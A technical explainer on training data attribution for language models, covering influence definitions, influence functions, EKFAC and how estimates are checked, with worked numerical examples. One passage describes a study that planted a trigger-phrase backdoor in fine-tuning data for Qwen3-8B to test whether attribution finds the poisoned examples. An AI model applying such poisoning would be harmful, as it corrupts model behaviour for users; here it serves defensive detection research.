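# Estimating and retrieving influential training examples for language models: why causal attribution is hard to scale

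## What training data attribution asks, and its two jobs

Training data attribution is a set of methods for tracing a machine-learning model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. Each method scores the training examples by their contribution to a chosen behaviour. The idea began in statistics, as a way to measure how much one unusual data point could shift a regression line. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, pose the general question of what effect each training example has on a model. With fifty data points, anyone can answer it by refitting the line without each point in turn, but nobody can retrain a language model that way for a billion documents, so most of the research is about alternatives.

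### An example: OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces most of the goblin mentions to an optional chat style called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentions. During training, a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style had favoured answers that mentioned creatures. The habit then also appeared in answers without that style, and OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs as training data can spread such a tic further.

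OpenAI got there by comparing outputs and rewards, and it also searched its training data for the offending words. The search turned up plenty of goblins and gremlins. It took further digging to work out that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons belonged to the same tic, and that most of the frogs were innocent. A developer in this position would rather have a list of training documents ranked by how much each one contributed to the habit, whatever words it contains. Attribution tries to supply that list. (Even a perfect list would have fallen a bit short here. The habit started with a reward, so the documents at the top would have been its carriers.)

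A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning continues training on a far smaller set of example conversations. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and shifts the model towards the better one. All of these stages use a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training changes the parameters in many small steps against the gradient. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing a text. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

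The query is the output or measured behaviour that someone wants to trace back to training data. It must be expressed as a number, such as the probability of one sentence about goblins or the count of goblins in 10,000 test answers. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains that many methods then compare the gradient a document would produce in training with the gradient the query produces. The document gets a positive score if the two point the same way, because a training step on it would have pushed the model towards the behaviour, and a negative score if they point in opposite directions.

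### Estimation and retrieval

Suppose the corpus is five documents and the query is the count of goblins in 10,000 test answers. A document's true effect is the change in that count if the developer retrains the model with the training data altered in a stated way, in this case by deleting the document. The table shows how much the count drops after each deletion, so a positive number means the document raised the count and a negative number means it lowered it. All the figures are invented.

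| Document | Contains "goblin"? | True effect | Careful estimator | Crude estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Fantasy story about a goblin king | Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| B. Chat answer that calls a software bug a "little goblin" | Yes | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| C. Playful programming tutorial, full of whimsical metaphors | No | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| D. Guide to filing a tax return | No | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
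| E. Style guide that warns against metaphor | No | −2.0 | −1.7 | −0.3 |

Estimation is the job of filling in the numbers. An estimator predicts the true effects without retraining the model, and the two right-hand columns show predictions from a good estimator and a bad one. Retrieval is the job of finding the rows with the largest numbers without filling in every row. This is easy with five rows, but it is a serious problem with the about 1.26 billion rows in the deduplicated training corpus of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

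Either job can fail while the other succeeds. Suppose the developer wants the top two documents by true effect, which are B and C. Scoring takes a lot of computation, so she runs a keyword search for "goblin" and applies the careful estimator only to the results, A and B. Both scores are close to the truth, but the list is wrong because the search missed C. Now suppose she has unlimited computing power but uses the crude estimator. She scores all five rows and correctly picks out the two highest scores, but they belong to A and B because the estimator wrongly scores A above C.

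Recall is the share of the wanted documents that a search returns. A claim about recall means little unless we know whether the wanted documents are those the estimator ranks highest, those with the largest true effects, or those a person has labelled as relevant. A labeller who went by the word "goblin" would have rated A and B fully relevant.

An estimator can also get the sizes of effects wrong and still work for retrieval. One that multiplied every true effect by ten would still find the most influential training examples, because retrieval only requires ranking them correctly.

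*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does only retrieval. Its system returns the training passages whose internal representations most resemble those of an output, which the paper describes as a proxy for influence "rather than a faithful or causal account". On estimation, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers actually filtered or reweighted the data.

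The tests for these two jobs differ in the same way. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution by the change in output if an example were removed or reweighted, and notes that retrieval benchmarks instead check whether known supporting examples rank first. *LoRIF* (2026) runs both kinds of test. Besides measuring causal effects, it had a language model rate the relevance of the top retrieved example for each of 1,000 queries on a scale from 1 to 5. Its method averaged 3.04 on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, against 2.49 for the older method LoGRA. These ratings are useful if a person will read the examples, but an example could probably score well without having influenced the output.

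Even a correct ranking may not explain much to a reader. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) observes that the highest-ranked examples tend to be outliers that influence nearly everything the model does, and often repeat one another.

### Who wants the answer

Developers want training data attribution for debugging. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, to contaminated data in its preference training. Filtering out the identified examples cut the behaviour by 63%, and switching their labels so that the rejected answer became the preferred one cut it by 78%. These figures measure the effect of an intervention, which is what matters to a developer with a misbehaving model.

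Auditors may want to know whether an answer comes from a company's private fine-tuning data or from general pretraining, or whether somebody has planted malicious examples. For them, missing a document can be worse than misjudging how much influence it had, so retrieval matters more than estimation.

Attribution is a less direct guide to data curation, the choice of what to train on next, than it seems. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the ones to train it on next. Ai2, describing the work of Matlin and colleagues on where OLMo 3's social reasoning comes from, likewise warns against reading the results as a recommendation to add more literature to the corpus.

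Attribution also matters to the people who wrote the training text. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists copyright compliance and an emerging "data economy" among the applications. Paying contributors according to their influence would depend heavily on estimation, because a list of the top hundred documents doesn't help the owner of the document ranked 40,000th, who needs an estimate of that document's influence.

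All of this requires access to the training data. Matlin and colleagues point out that a model with public weights but a private corpus is unsuitable for document-level attribution by outsiders, which is why models with public training data, such as OLMo, appear so often in this literature.

### The argument in five premises

The case that causal attribution is hard to scale rests on five premises, and they are not equally secure.

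1. A useful answer is causal. Someone who deletes documents wants the behaviour to change, and a high score does not guarantee that it will. Matlin and colleagues call their own scores associational, and they tested them by making OLMo 3 "unlearn" highly ranked documents, that is, by further training meant to undo what the model had learned from them. On SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, accuracy fell further than after unlearning random documents on the same topics. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the ranked documents did no more damage than random ones. The premise is weakest for a reader who merely wants to check a fact, since any reliable document that states the fact will do.

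2. At scale, the causal effect can only be approximated. *STRIDE* (2026) calls actual retraining the most rigorous way to measure influence, and the simplest version of it, leave-one-out, needs a fresh model for every document. For OLMo 3 that would mean 1.26 billion training runs. Checking even a sample is expensive. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studied how models learn grammar, using models small enough to train on a single H100 processor in about a day. Training all 275 of them, most of the cost of its causal checks, took about 5,700 processor-hours. The influence estimates, by an approximation called EKFAC, took 190 hours on the L40S, a slower chip. There is also more than one quantity to approximate: Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that a different definition of the effect can produce a different ranking even when the computation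 is exact.

3. Scoring every example costs about as much as a pass over the corpus. To get a document's gradient, a computer runs the model over the document and then works backwards through the calculation, and training on the document takes the same work. This is a large bill but not an impossible one. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* retrieved influential examples for an 8-billion-parameter model from over 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) without any pre-filtering. OLMo 3's training mix runs to about 6 trillion. Keeping the gradients for later queries is a further difficulty. An uncompressed gradient has one number per parameter, so at two bytes each a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes per document, or some 18 exabytes for the whole corpus. Practical methods therefore compress the gradients heavily, which adds another layer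 of approximation.

4. Skipping examples risks missing the important ones, and cheap checks cannot rule this out. Matlin and colleagues scored 5.68 million of OLMo 3's documents, less than half of one percent, in a project that used about 37,000 GPU-hours in all. That was reasonable for their purpose, because they averaged the scores over broad regions of the corpus. A hunt for individual documents is different. Suppose a shortlist has left out 100 important documents among a billion unscored ones. A random check of a million of those would contain none of the 100 about nine times in ten, so a clean result says very little. Ruling them out takes either a full scan or some mathematical bound on how large the unscored effects could be.

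5. Some behaviours have no short list of responsible examples. Anthropic, reporting on its own study of influence functions, found that a small fraction of the training data carried most of the influence on a typical response, yet that the influence of any single sequence was still slight. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that a group of related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of its members' separate effects, so a ranking of individuals can overlook the group. The most discouraging case comes from *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, whose researchers tried to stop a fine-tuned OLMo model from telling people "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling". Removing the 10% of documents that the attribution methods ranked highest did not make the model say it any less, although the same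 methods had worked on a test set with deliberately harmful examples mixed in. More computing power would ease the three premises about cost and coverage. It would not produce a short list where none exists.

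## What the effect of a training example means

In the goblin example, a document's true effect was the difference made by deleting it and retraining the model. Researchers also use several other alterations, and each defines a different effect.

Let D be the full training set, N the number of examples in it, z a single example, and m(S) the query measurement on a model trained on the set S. If the query is the goblin count, m(D) is the count for the developer's actual model. For now, we assume that training twice on the same data gives the same model, although this is false.

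### Five definitions

The leave-one-out effect is the difference that deleting one example makes:

m(D) − m(D without z)

Deletion is all or nothing, which is awkward for methods that rely on gradients. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe the usual way round this, which is to give the example a weight and vary it smoothly. Training minimises the average loss, in which each example has weight 1/N. Lower the weight of z by a small amount ε, and the measurement after training becomes m(ε). The reweighting effect is the rate at which the measurement falls:

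−dm/dε, at ε = 0

Lowering the weight by 1/N would remove the example, so multiplying this rate by 1/N gives a linear forecast of the leave-one-out effect. Influence functions estimate the rate from gradients and curvature. The forecast is inaccurate if the measurement doesn't change linearly as the weight falls from 1/N to zero.

The extra-step effect starts from the finished model and trains it a little more. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, describe it as the change in loss after one additional training step on z. With θ for the finished model's parameters, m(θ) for the measurement on that model and η for the size of the step, it is

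m(θ − η × gradient of the loss on z) − m(θ)

This needs no retraining, but it measures a different effect, the one z would have on the model now. The same document may have had a much larger or smaller effect when training originally reached it.

The group effect is the leave-one-out effect for a set of examples T:

m(D) − m(D without T)

All of these definitions compare the model with one trained on nearly everything else. The remaining approach is to average an example's effect over many different backgrounds. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how players should share a joint payoff, adds the examples to the training set one at a time in a random order. Each example gets credit for the change when it arrives, averaged over all possible orders:

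average of [m(examples before z, plus z) − m(examples before z)]

Datamodels get at a similar average by regression. A researcher trains models on many random subsets S and fits a linear formula to the results:

m(S) ≈ b + the sum of the weights w of the examples in S

The effect of z is then its weight. *STRIDE* points out that most scalable methods implicitly assume this additive form, even when they don't fit an additive model.

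### Two documents that state the same fact

Suppose documents P and Q both give the birth year of an obscure poet, and nothing else in the corpus does. A model gives the right year with probability 0.9 if it was trained on either document or both, and with probability 0.1 if it was trained on neither.

| Definition | Effect of P | Effect of Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
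| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Datamodel, subsets with half the corpus | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Datamodel, subsets with 90% of the corpus | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The group effect of P and Q is 0.8. The leave-one-out effects are zero because the model can still learn the year from the remaining document. The reweighting and extra-step effects would probably be small too, since the model already predicts the year correctly and a slight change to its training would make little difference.

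All of these numbers are correct, but they suit different purposes. Zero is the right number for a developer who wants to know whether deleting P would make the model forget, because it would not. For splitting a royalty between the two owners, 0.4 each looks fair, and zero each would be absurd.

The two datamodel rows differ because P matters only when Q is absent, and Q is absent more often from subsets with half the corpus than from subsets with 90% of it. A datamodel weight therefore means little without the subset size. The straight-line fit is also rather poor. With half-size subsets, it predicts a probability of 0.3 when both documents are missing, although the true value is 0.1, and an impossible 1.1 when both are present.

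### Why single effects don't add up

Ordinary linear regression has exact formulas for deleting data points, which show how far a sum of single effects can be from the true effect. Each point has a leverage h, between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the point pulls the fitted line towards itself. The true effect of deleting a point is its influence-function estimate divided by 1 − h, so the estimate is 10% too low at a leverage of 0.1 and 90% too low at 0.9. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this error can put the wrong point at the top of the ranking, because the estimate most understates the effects of points with extreme leverage.

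Correcting every single effect doesn't rescue the sum. For c identical copies of a point, Hu and colleagues prove that

effect of deleting all c copies ÷ effect of deleting one = c(1 − h) ÷ (1 − ch)

With two copies, each with a leverage of 0.4, the ratio is 1.2 ÷ 0.2 = 6, whereas adding up the single effects would give 2. The sum is too low because when only one copy is removed, the other holds the line in place, much as document Q does for the poet's birth year. As the leverage approaches one half, the ratio grows without limit.

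The error can also be in the opposite direction. In another of their examples, the two points with the largest positive single effects partly cancel, so deleting both changes the prediction less than deleting just one.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, fix part of this problem with little extra computation. They recompute the curvature as if each example were absent, which in logistic regression again amounts to dividing its influence score by 1 − h, and then add up the corrected scores. They tested the method on five datasets of images, text and audio by deleting groups of 0.1% to 5% of the training examples and refitting a logistic regression. The sums of ordinary influence scores typically understated the change, while the rescaled sums were mostly close to it. In a cat-versus-dog classification task, the ordinary sums also ranked the groups in the wrong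 order.

Their work also suggests why influence functions often rank examples well even when they estimate the sizes of their effects poorly. If most examples have similar leverage, every score shrinks by a similar factor and the ranking stays the same.

But rescaling corrects only for an example's own leverage and ignores the overlap between examples. For the two copies with leverage 0.4 in a linear regression, the rescaled sum is still twice the single effect, while the true combined effect is still six times the single effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins's error bound assumes little overlap between examples, which isn't true of high-leverage copies.

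One way to look for the most influential group of examples is to score them all, delete the top one, rescore the rest and repeat. Hu and colleagues find that this works better than scoring once, including on small neural networks, but it can still fail. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives an example with five points, where deleting the three leftmost would flatten the fitted line completely. A fourth point, A, looks more important than any of those three alone, so the procedure deletes A first and can never put it back. Trying every group would avoid this mistake, but a thousand documents contain more than 10²³ groups of ten.

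This evidence comes from regression and small networks, and nobody can check the equivalent claims exactly on a large language model. But web text contains many near-copies, so the findings probably apply to language models too.

### Exact effects, different rankings

Li and colleagues measured how much the definitions disagree on ordinary data, without contrived duplicates, using a logistic regression model that classifies small pictures of clothing. Because the model has a single best solution, they could compute the effects very accurately and rule out bad approximation as the cause of any disagreement. They ranked 1,000 training images for each of 1,000 queries and measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

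| Comparison | τ | Overlap of the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and a weight increase of 0.00001 | 0.98 | 94% |
| Deletion and a weight increase of 0.1 | 0.77 | 59% |
| One extra step and five extra steps | 0.96 | 91% |
| One extra step and the reweighting effect | 0.04 | 38% |
| Change in the query's loss and change in its logit | 0.41 | 79% |

(A logit is the raw score a model gives an answer before converting the scores to probabilities.)

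Deleting an image and slightly changing its weight give almost interchangeable results here. The weight increase of 0.1 is extreme. If the 20,000 training images share a total weight of 1, as is usual, it equals adding 2,000 copies of one image. The effect of an extra training step has near-zero agreement with the effect of reweighting, which lets the model settle at a new optimum. But the two share 38% of their top images, against 5% by chance, so a shortlist could be less wrong than the full ranking.

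Li and colleagues also compared deletion and reweighting on a small neural network trained on photographs and found almost no agreement. The two definitions gave effects in opposite directions roughly nine times out of ten. This result may be an artefact, because if the network had not finished training, further optimisation would lower the loss whichever image the experimenters altered.

The choice of measurement mattered just as much on a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. They planted a backdoor in 500 of these, so that a trigger phrase in certain contexts produced a wrong answer. They ranked the training examples with TracIn, a method that compares gradients at several points during training. The ranking found the planted examples with an average precision of 0.48 when the query was the loss on the whole response, and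 0.87 when it was the logit of the target answer. A random order scores about 0.1. Deleting the top 10% of the logit-based ranking cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, about as much as deleting the planted examples themselves.

No measurement was best in every case. When the planted fault was a mismatched explanation rather than a wrong answer, a simple gradient comparison scored 0.60 using the loss on the explanation and 0.24 using a measurement based on the answer. A developer can therefore pick a good estimator and still get a poor list of examples if the measurement doesn't suit the fault.

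### One document among billions

A random seed sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples, so two runs on the same data with different seeds give different models. Suppose the goblin count has a standard deviation of 20 between seeds, and one document among billions raises it by 0.02 on average. By the standard formula for comparing two means, a developer would need about 16 × (20 ÷ 0.02)², or 16 million, training runs with the document and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

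Nguyen and colleagues showed in 2023 that randomness in training can obscure the effect of a single example, even on tiny datasets. They trained small image classifiers with and without each training example, using ten random starts and the last five saved versions of each run. For each pair of a training and a test image, they then computed a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the example had no effect. The average p-value was 0.33 with 150 images of handwritten digits and 0.69 with 500 photographs, far above the customary threshold of 0.05. When they fixed the starting parameters and varied only the order of the digit images, the average fell to 0.025, so most of the noise in the digit experiment came from the starting parameters. They found some pairs with a consistent effect and advised people to trust attribution only for those.

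Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that the noise is there but draw a different conclusion, that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". If training is random, m(D) is a distribution of possible results, and attribution should predict how that distribution changes when an example goes. The simplest version compares averages over seeds:

average of m(D) − average of m(D without z)

Other versions compare the spread, or the distance between the whole distributions. In a small regression task, deleting one example barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Any score based on the average would have been low for that example.

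This gives the 0.02 goblins a clear meaning, but it doesn't reduce the 32 million training runs needed to confirm them. It also changes the question slightly, because a distribution describes what a training recipe tends to produce, while a developer with a misbehaving chatbot has only one draw from it. Some of that chatbot's habits may depend more on the seed than on any document.

### How researchers check an estimate

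Deleting a large part of the corpus has a much bigger effect than deleting one document, so the effect is easier to distinguish from noise. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) relies on this. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and measure each model's output on the query. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the measured outputs.

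This illustration uses the five documents from the goblin example, their careful and crude scores, and four subsets of three documents each. The counts after retraining are invented.

| Training subset | Goblins after retraining | Sum of careful scores | Sum of crude scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 14 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| B, C, E | 15 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| A, D, E | 8 | −1.3 | 4.7 |
| C, D, E | 11 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

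Ranked by count from highest to lowest, the subsets in the four rows come 2nd, 1st, 4th and 3rd. The careful sums give the same ranks, so the careful estimator's LDS is 1. The crude sums rank the subsets 1st, 3rd, 2nd and 4th. These ranks differ from the count ranks by 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the squares of the differences add up to 10. For four subsets, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 10 ÷ (4 × 15) = 0, so the crude estimator's LDS is 0.

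Suppose an unlucky seed swaps the top two counts, so that the first subset gives 15 goblins and the second 14. The careful estimator's score drops to 0.8 and the crude one's rises to 0.4, although neither estimator has changed. Real tests therefore need many subsets, preferably with several seeds for each.

An estimator can have a high LDS even if its top-ranked documents aren't the most influential, because a sum over a random half of a million-document corpus hardly depends on whether the estimator has found the right ten. LDS is also a weak test for redundant facts. If ten documents state a fact, a random half of the corpus omits all ten only about once in 1,024 draws, so the test almost never includes a model trained without that fact.

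Hu and colleagues question additive measures like the LDS for a related reason, since the effect of a group of examples often isn't the sum of their individual effects. *STRIDE* trains its estimator with a term that rewards the additive structure the LDS measures. This should raise its LDS score, but it can't make the underlying effects additive. The LDS also uses only the ranks of average results, so it can't detect errors of scale or changes in spread. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose variants that would detect changes in spread.

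Retraining large models also takes too much compute. *STRIDE* ran its main pretraining tests on models with between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* rules out retraining checks for full-scale pretraining and uses a tail-patch test instead. This test trains the finished model for one step on a single retrieved example, using the original pretraining settings, and measures the change in the probability of the target text. If that probability rose from 0.20 to 0.23, the example would score 0.03. The paper averages the change over the top ten examples for each of 5,415 facts.

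The tail-patch test measures the extra-step effect directly and takes little enough compute to run on an 8-billion-parameter model. But a document that was never in the training data can pass the test if training the finished model on it improves the model's predictions. A document from which the model did learn a fact may score close to zero because the finished model already predicts that fact well. The test also covers only the examples a search returned, so it can't detect those the search missed.

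Measuring the effect of one extra training step also favors gradient-based methods, because a training step follows the gradient. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the gradient-based scores tracked the extra-step effect fairly well, but none of their averages tracked the leave-one-out effect. On Li and colleagues' clothing pictures, ranking the images by the effect of one extra step barely predicted their order once the model had settled at a new optimum.

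## Influence functions and the EKFAC approximation

Influence functions estimate the reweighting effect of a training example from two gradients and the curvature of the training loss, all computed on the trained model. In this section, the measurement is the model's loss on the query, which falls as the model becomes more likely to produce the query text.

### Deriving the score

Write L(z) for the loss on a training example z, L(q) for the loss on the query, J for the average loss over the training set, and ∇ for a gradient. If a developer lowers the weight of z by a small amount ε, training minimises

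J − ε L(z)

At a minimum the gradient is zero, because otherwise a small step would reduce the loss further. The new parameters therefore satisfy

∇J − ε ∇L(z) = 0

At the old parameters ∇J was zero, so the parameters have to move until ∇J equals ε ∇L(z). The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of J, and multiplying it by a small move Δθ gives the resulting change in ∇J. Setting H Δθ equal to ε ∇L(z) and solving for the move gives

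Δθ = ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The query loss then changes by roughly the dot product of ∇L(q) with this move (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). Dividing by ε gives the influence score:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z lowers its weight by 1/N, so the formula predicts that the query loss will rise by I(z, q)/N. A positive score therefore means that training on z lowers the query loss, and a negative score means that it raises the loss.

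Papers differ on the sign of influence scores. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, put a minus sign in front of the formula because they consider raising the weight of z, so their positive scores belong to harmful examples. Comparing two ranked lists therefore requires checking which end of each list holds the helpful examples.

### A check on four numbers

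Suppose the training set is the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model has a single parameter θ, which is its prediction for every number. If the loss is half the squared error, the best θ is the mean, 4, and the curvature is 1. The gradient of the loss on the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Removing 10 lowers its weight by 1/4, so the formula gives a change in θ of −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the actual change is −2.

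The forecast of −1.5 is too small because it uses the curvature of the full training set. The number 10 supplies a quarter of that curvature, so removing 10 removes that quarter too. This is the same leverage problem that arises in linear regression, and dividing −1.5 by 1 − 1/4 gives the exact change, −2. With a million numbers, the same error would be one part in a million.

For a query of 9, the gradient is 4 − 9 = −5, so the score of 10 is (−5) × (−6) = 30, and the formula predicts that removing 10 will raise the query loss by 7.5. The loss actually rises by 12, from 12.5 to 24.5, so the prediction has the right sign but is much too small. For a query of 0, the score is −24 and the predicted change is a fall of 6, which is exactly right only because two errors cancel.

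### Three assumptions that language models break

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that the change in weight is tiny.

Language model training normally stops before reaching a minimum, because further training costs money and can make the model worse on new text. The gradient of J is then not zero, which violates the derivation's starting assumption. The loss can also curve downwards in some directions away from a minimum. The formula divides by the curvature, so negative curvature in a direction reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the score.

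The Hessian has no inverse if the loss is completely flat in some direction. Suppose two parameters a and b affect predictions only through their product. Doubling a and halving b then changes nothing, so the curvature along that path is zero and the formula divides by zero. Large networks have many such redundancies. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard classical influence functions as ill-defined for these networks.

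The third assumption is reasonable for one document among a billion, but people often use influence scores to choose thousands of examples to delete. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, deleting or doubling the highest- or lowest-ranked 2.5% of the fine-tuning data did not reliably shift the behaviour of four language models in the predicted direction.

### The repaired formula

Researchers get round the first two problems by changing the curvature matrix. They first replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. The training loss can curve because the loss is a curved function of the model's outputs and because the outputs are a curved function of the parameters. G keeps only the first source of curvature and treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. The usual loss for language models never curves downwards as a function of the outputs, so G has no negative curvature, though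 it can still be flat in some directions.

G is also practical to estimate for a language model. We can use ordinary gradients, provided that we sample the "correct" next word from the model's predictions instead of taking it from the training text.

The other change is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ (G + λ × identity matrix)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

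Damping barely changes the factor that multiplies the gradient in high-curvature directions, but greatly reduces it in low-curvature ones. With λ at 0.1, the factor falls from 0.1 to 0.099 in a direction with a curvature of 10, and from 1,000 to 9.9 in a direction with a curvature of 0.001.

Damping keeps the computation from dividing by zero, but Kreer and colleagues note that it is also equivalent to adding a penalty to the training loss for moving away from the trained parameters. Retraining without a document involves no such penalty, so the choice of λ is part of the definition of what the score estimates.

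### What the damped formula estimates

Bae and colleagues took up this problem in 2022, in a paper with the apt title *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* They split the gap between influence scores and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from new random parameters, whereas the formula starts from the finished model.
- Damping holds the parameters close to their finished values.
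- The finished model had not reached a minimum, so further training would move it even if the data stayed the same.
- The formula makes a straight-line forecast.
- The computer only approximates the inverse of the curvature matrix.

According to Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points*, a teaching page from a university research group, the first three parts account for most of the gap, and the other two are orders of magnitude smaller.

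Bae and colleagues therefore defined a different target that leaves out the first three, called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it for a document z, a developer would start from the finished model and look for parameters that minimise

average change in the predictions on the training data − ε L(z) + (λ/2) × squared distance from the finished parameters

The middle term pushes the model to do worse on z. The other two keep its predictions on everything else from changing and its parameters from moving far from their current values. Influence scores match this target closely.

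A damped influence score is closer to the effect of making a finished model unlearn a document than to the effect of retraining without it. In the goblin example, the whimsical programming tutorial's score estimates how the model's output would shift if the developer nudged it to forget the tutorial and otherwise behave as before. Leave-one-out concerns the model that would have resulted from training without the tutorial. The two could differ a lot if the tutorial changed the course of training early on. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, expect the method to miss changes of that kind, such as the formation of complex circuits.

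Random seeds may also explain some of the gap. Retraining from scratch changes the seed as well as the starting point, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to noise from the seed.

### How EKFAC works

The damped formula still requires the inverse of a huge matrix. For a model with 7 billion parameters, G has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EKFAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces G with an approximation that a computer can store and invert. It came from research on faster training, and Grosse and colleagues were the first to use it for influence functions.

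1. Treat each layer separately. EKFAC keeps one block of G for each layer and sets every entry that links two layers to zero. This helps less than one might hope. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block has 16.8 million squared, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, entries. At two bytes each, that is about 560 terabytes for one layer.

2. Write the block as a product of two small matrices. The gradient for the weight that joins an input to an output is the input's value times the gradient at the output. Each entry of the block is therefore an average of two inputs multiplied by two output gradients. EKFAC's predecessor, K-FAC, assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently, so that the average of the product equals the product of the averages. It then needs only the matrix A, which holds the average products of pairs of inputs, and the matrix S, which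 holds the average products of pairs of output gradients. (They are covariance matrices, apart from not subtracting the means.) Each has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, which makes about 34 million in all, or 67 megabytes. The rule for rebuilding the large block from the two small matrices is called the Kronecker product.

3. Rotate to new axes. Every matrix of this kind has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks things. The amount of stretching is the eigenvalue. Pairing each of the 4,096 eigenvectors of A with each of those of S gives 16.8 million directions for the layer's weights. If K-FAC's assumption holds, the curvature acts separately along each one, and its size is the eigenvalue from A times the eigenvalue from S.

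4. Correct the eigenvalues. EKFAC keeps the directions but discards those products. It measures the curvature along each direction instead, by projecting sampled gradients onto it and averaging their squares. This adds 16.8 million numbers, so the complete approximation takes about 50 million, or three times as many as the layer has weights.

5. Divide and rotate back. To apply the inverse to a query gradient, the computer expresses the gradient in the new axes, divides each component by its eigenvalue plus λ, and returns to the original axes.

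The first four steps happen once for each model and the fifth once for each query. Scoring a document then requires computing only its gradient and one dot product.

K-FAC's independence assumption can give the wrong curvature even for a layer with a single weight. Suppose there are two training tokens, and the input and output gradient are both 2 on the first and both 0 on the second. The true curvature is the average of (2 × 2)² and 0, which is 8. If instead the input is 2 and the output gradient is 0 on the first token, and the reverse on the second, the true curvature is 0. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 2, by the average squared output gradient, 2, and gets 4 in both cases. The correction in step 4 recovers the true values, 8 and 0.

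In principle, the eigenvalue correction matters more for language models, because a document's gradient is a sum over its tokens. If the tokens' gradients are unrelated, the curvature grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and if they are identical, it grows with the square of that number. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. Grosse and colleagues point out that different directions probably fall at different points between these extremes. A direction related to grammar may change from word to word, while one related to the topic persists through the passage. They fitted A and S as though the tokens were independent, then corrected the eigenvalues using the gradients of entire sequences.

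EKFAC adjusts eigenvalues along fixed axes, each of which pairs an input direction with an output direction, so no choice of eigenvalues can capture curvature that does not align with those axes. Kreer and colleagues note that this error would persist even with unlimited data for fitting.

### Ranking two documents by hand

Suppose a model has only two directions, and the axes are already the eigenvectors. The query gradient is q = (2, 2), and the gradients of two documents are z = (3, 1) and z′ = (4, 0). A plain dot product can't separate them:

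q · z = 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 8

q · z′ = 2 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 8

Let the eigenvalues be 9 and 0.5, with damping of 0.5. Dividing the query gradient by 9.5 and 1 turns it into about (0.21, 2), and the scores become

I(z, q) = 0.21 × 3 + 2 × 1 ≈ 2.63

I(z′, q) = 0.21 × 4 + 2 × 0 ≈ 0.84

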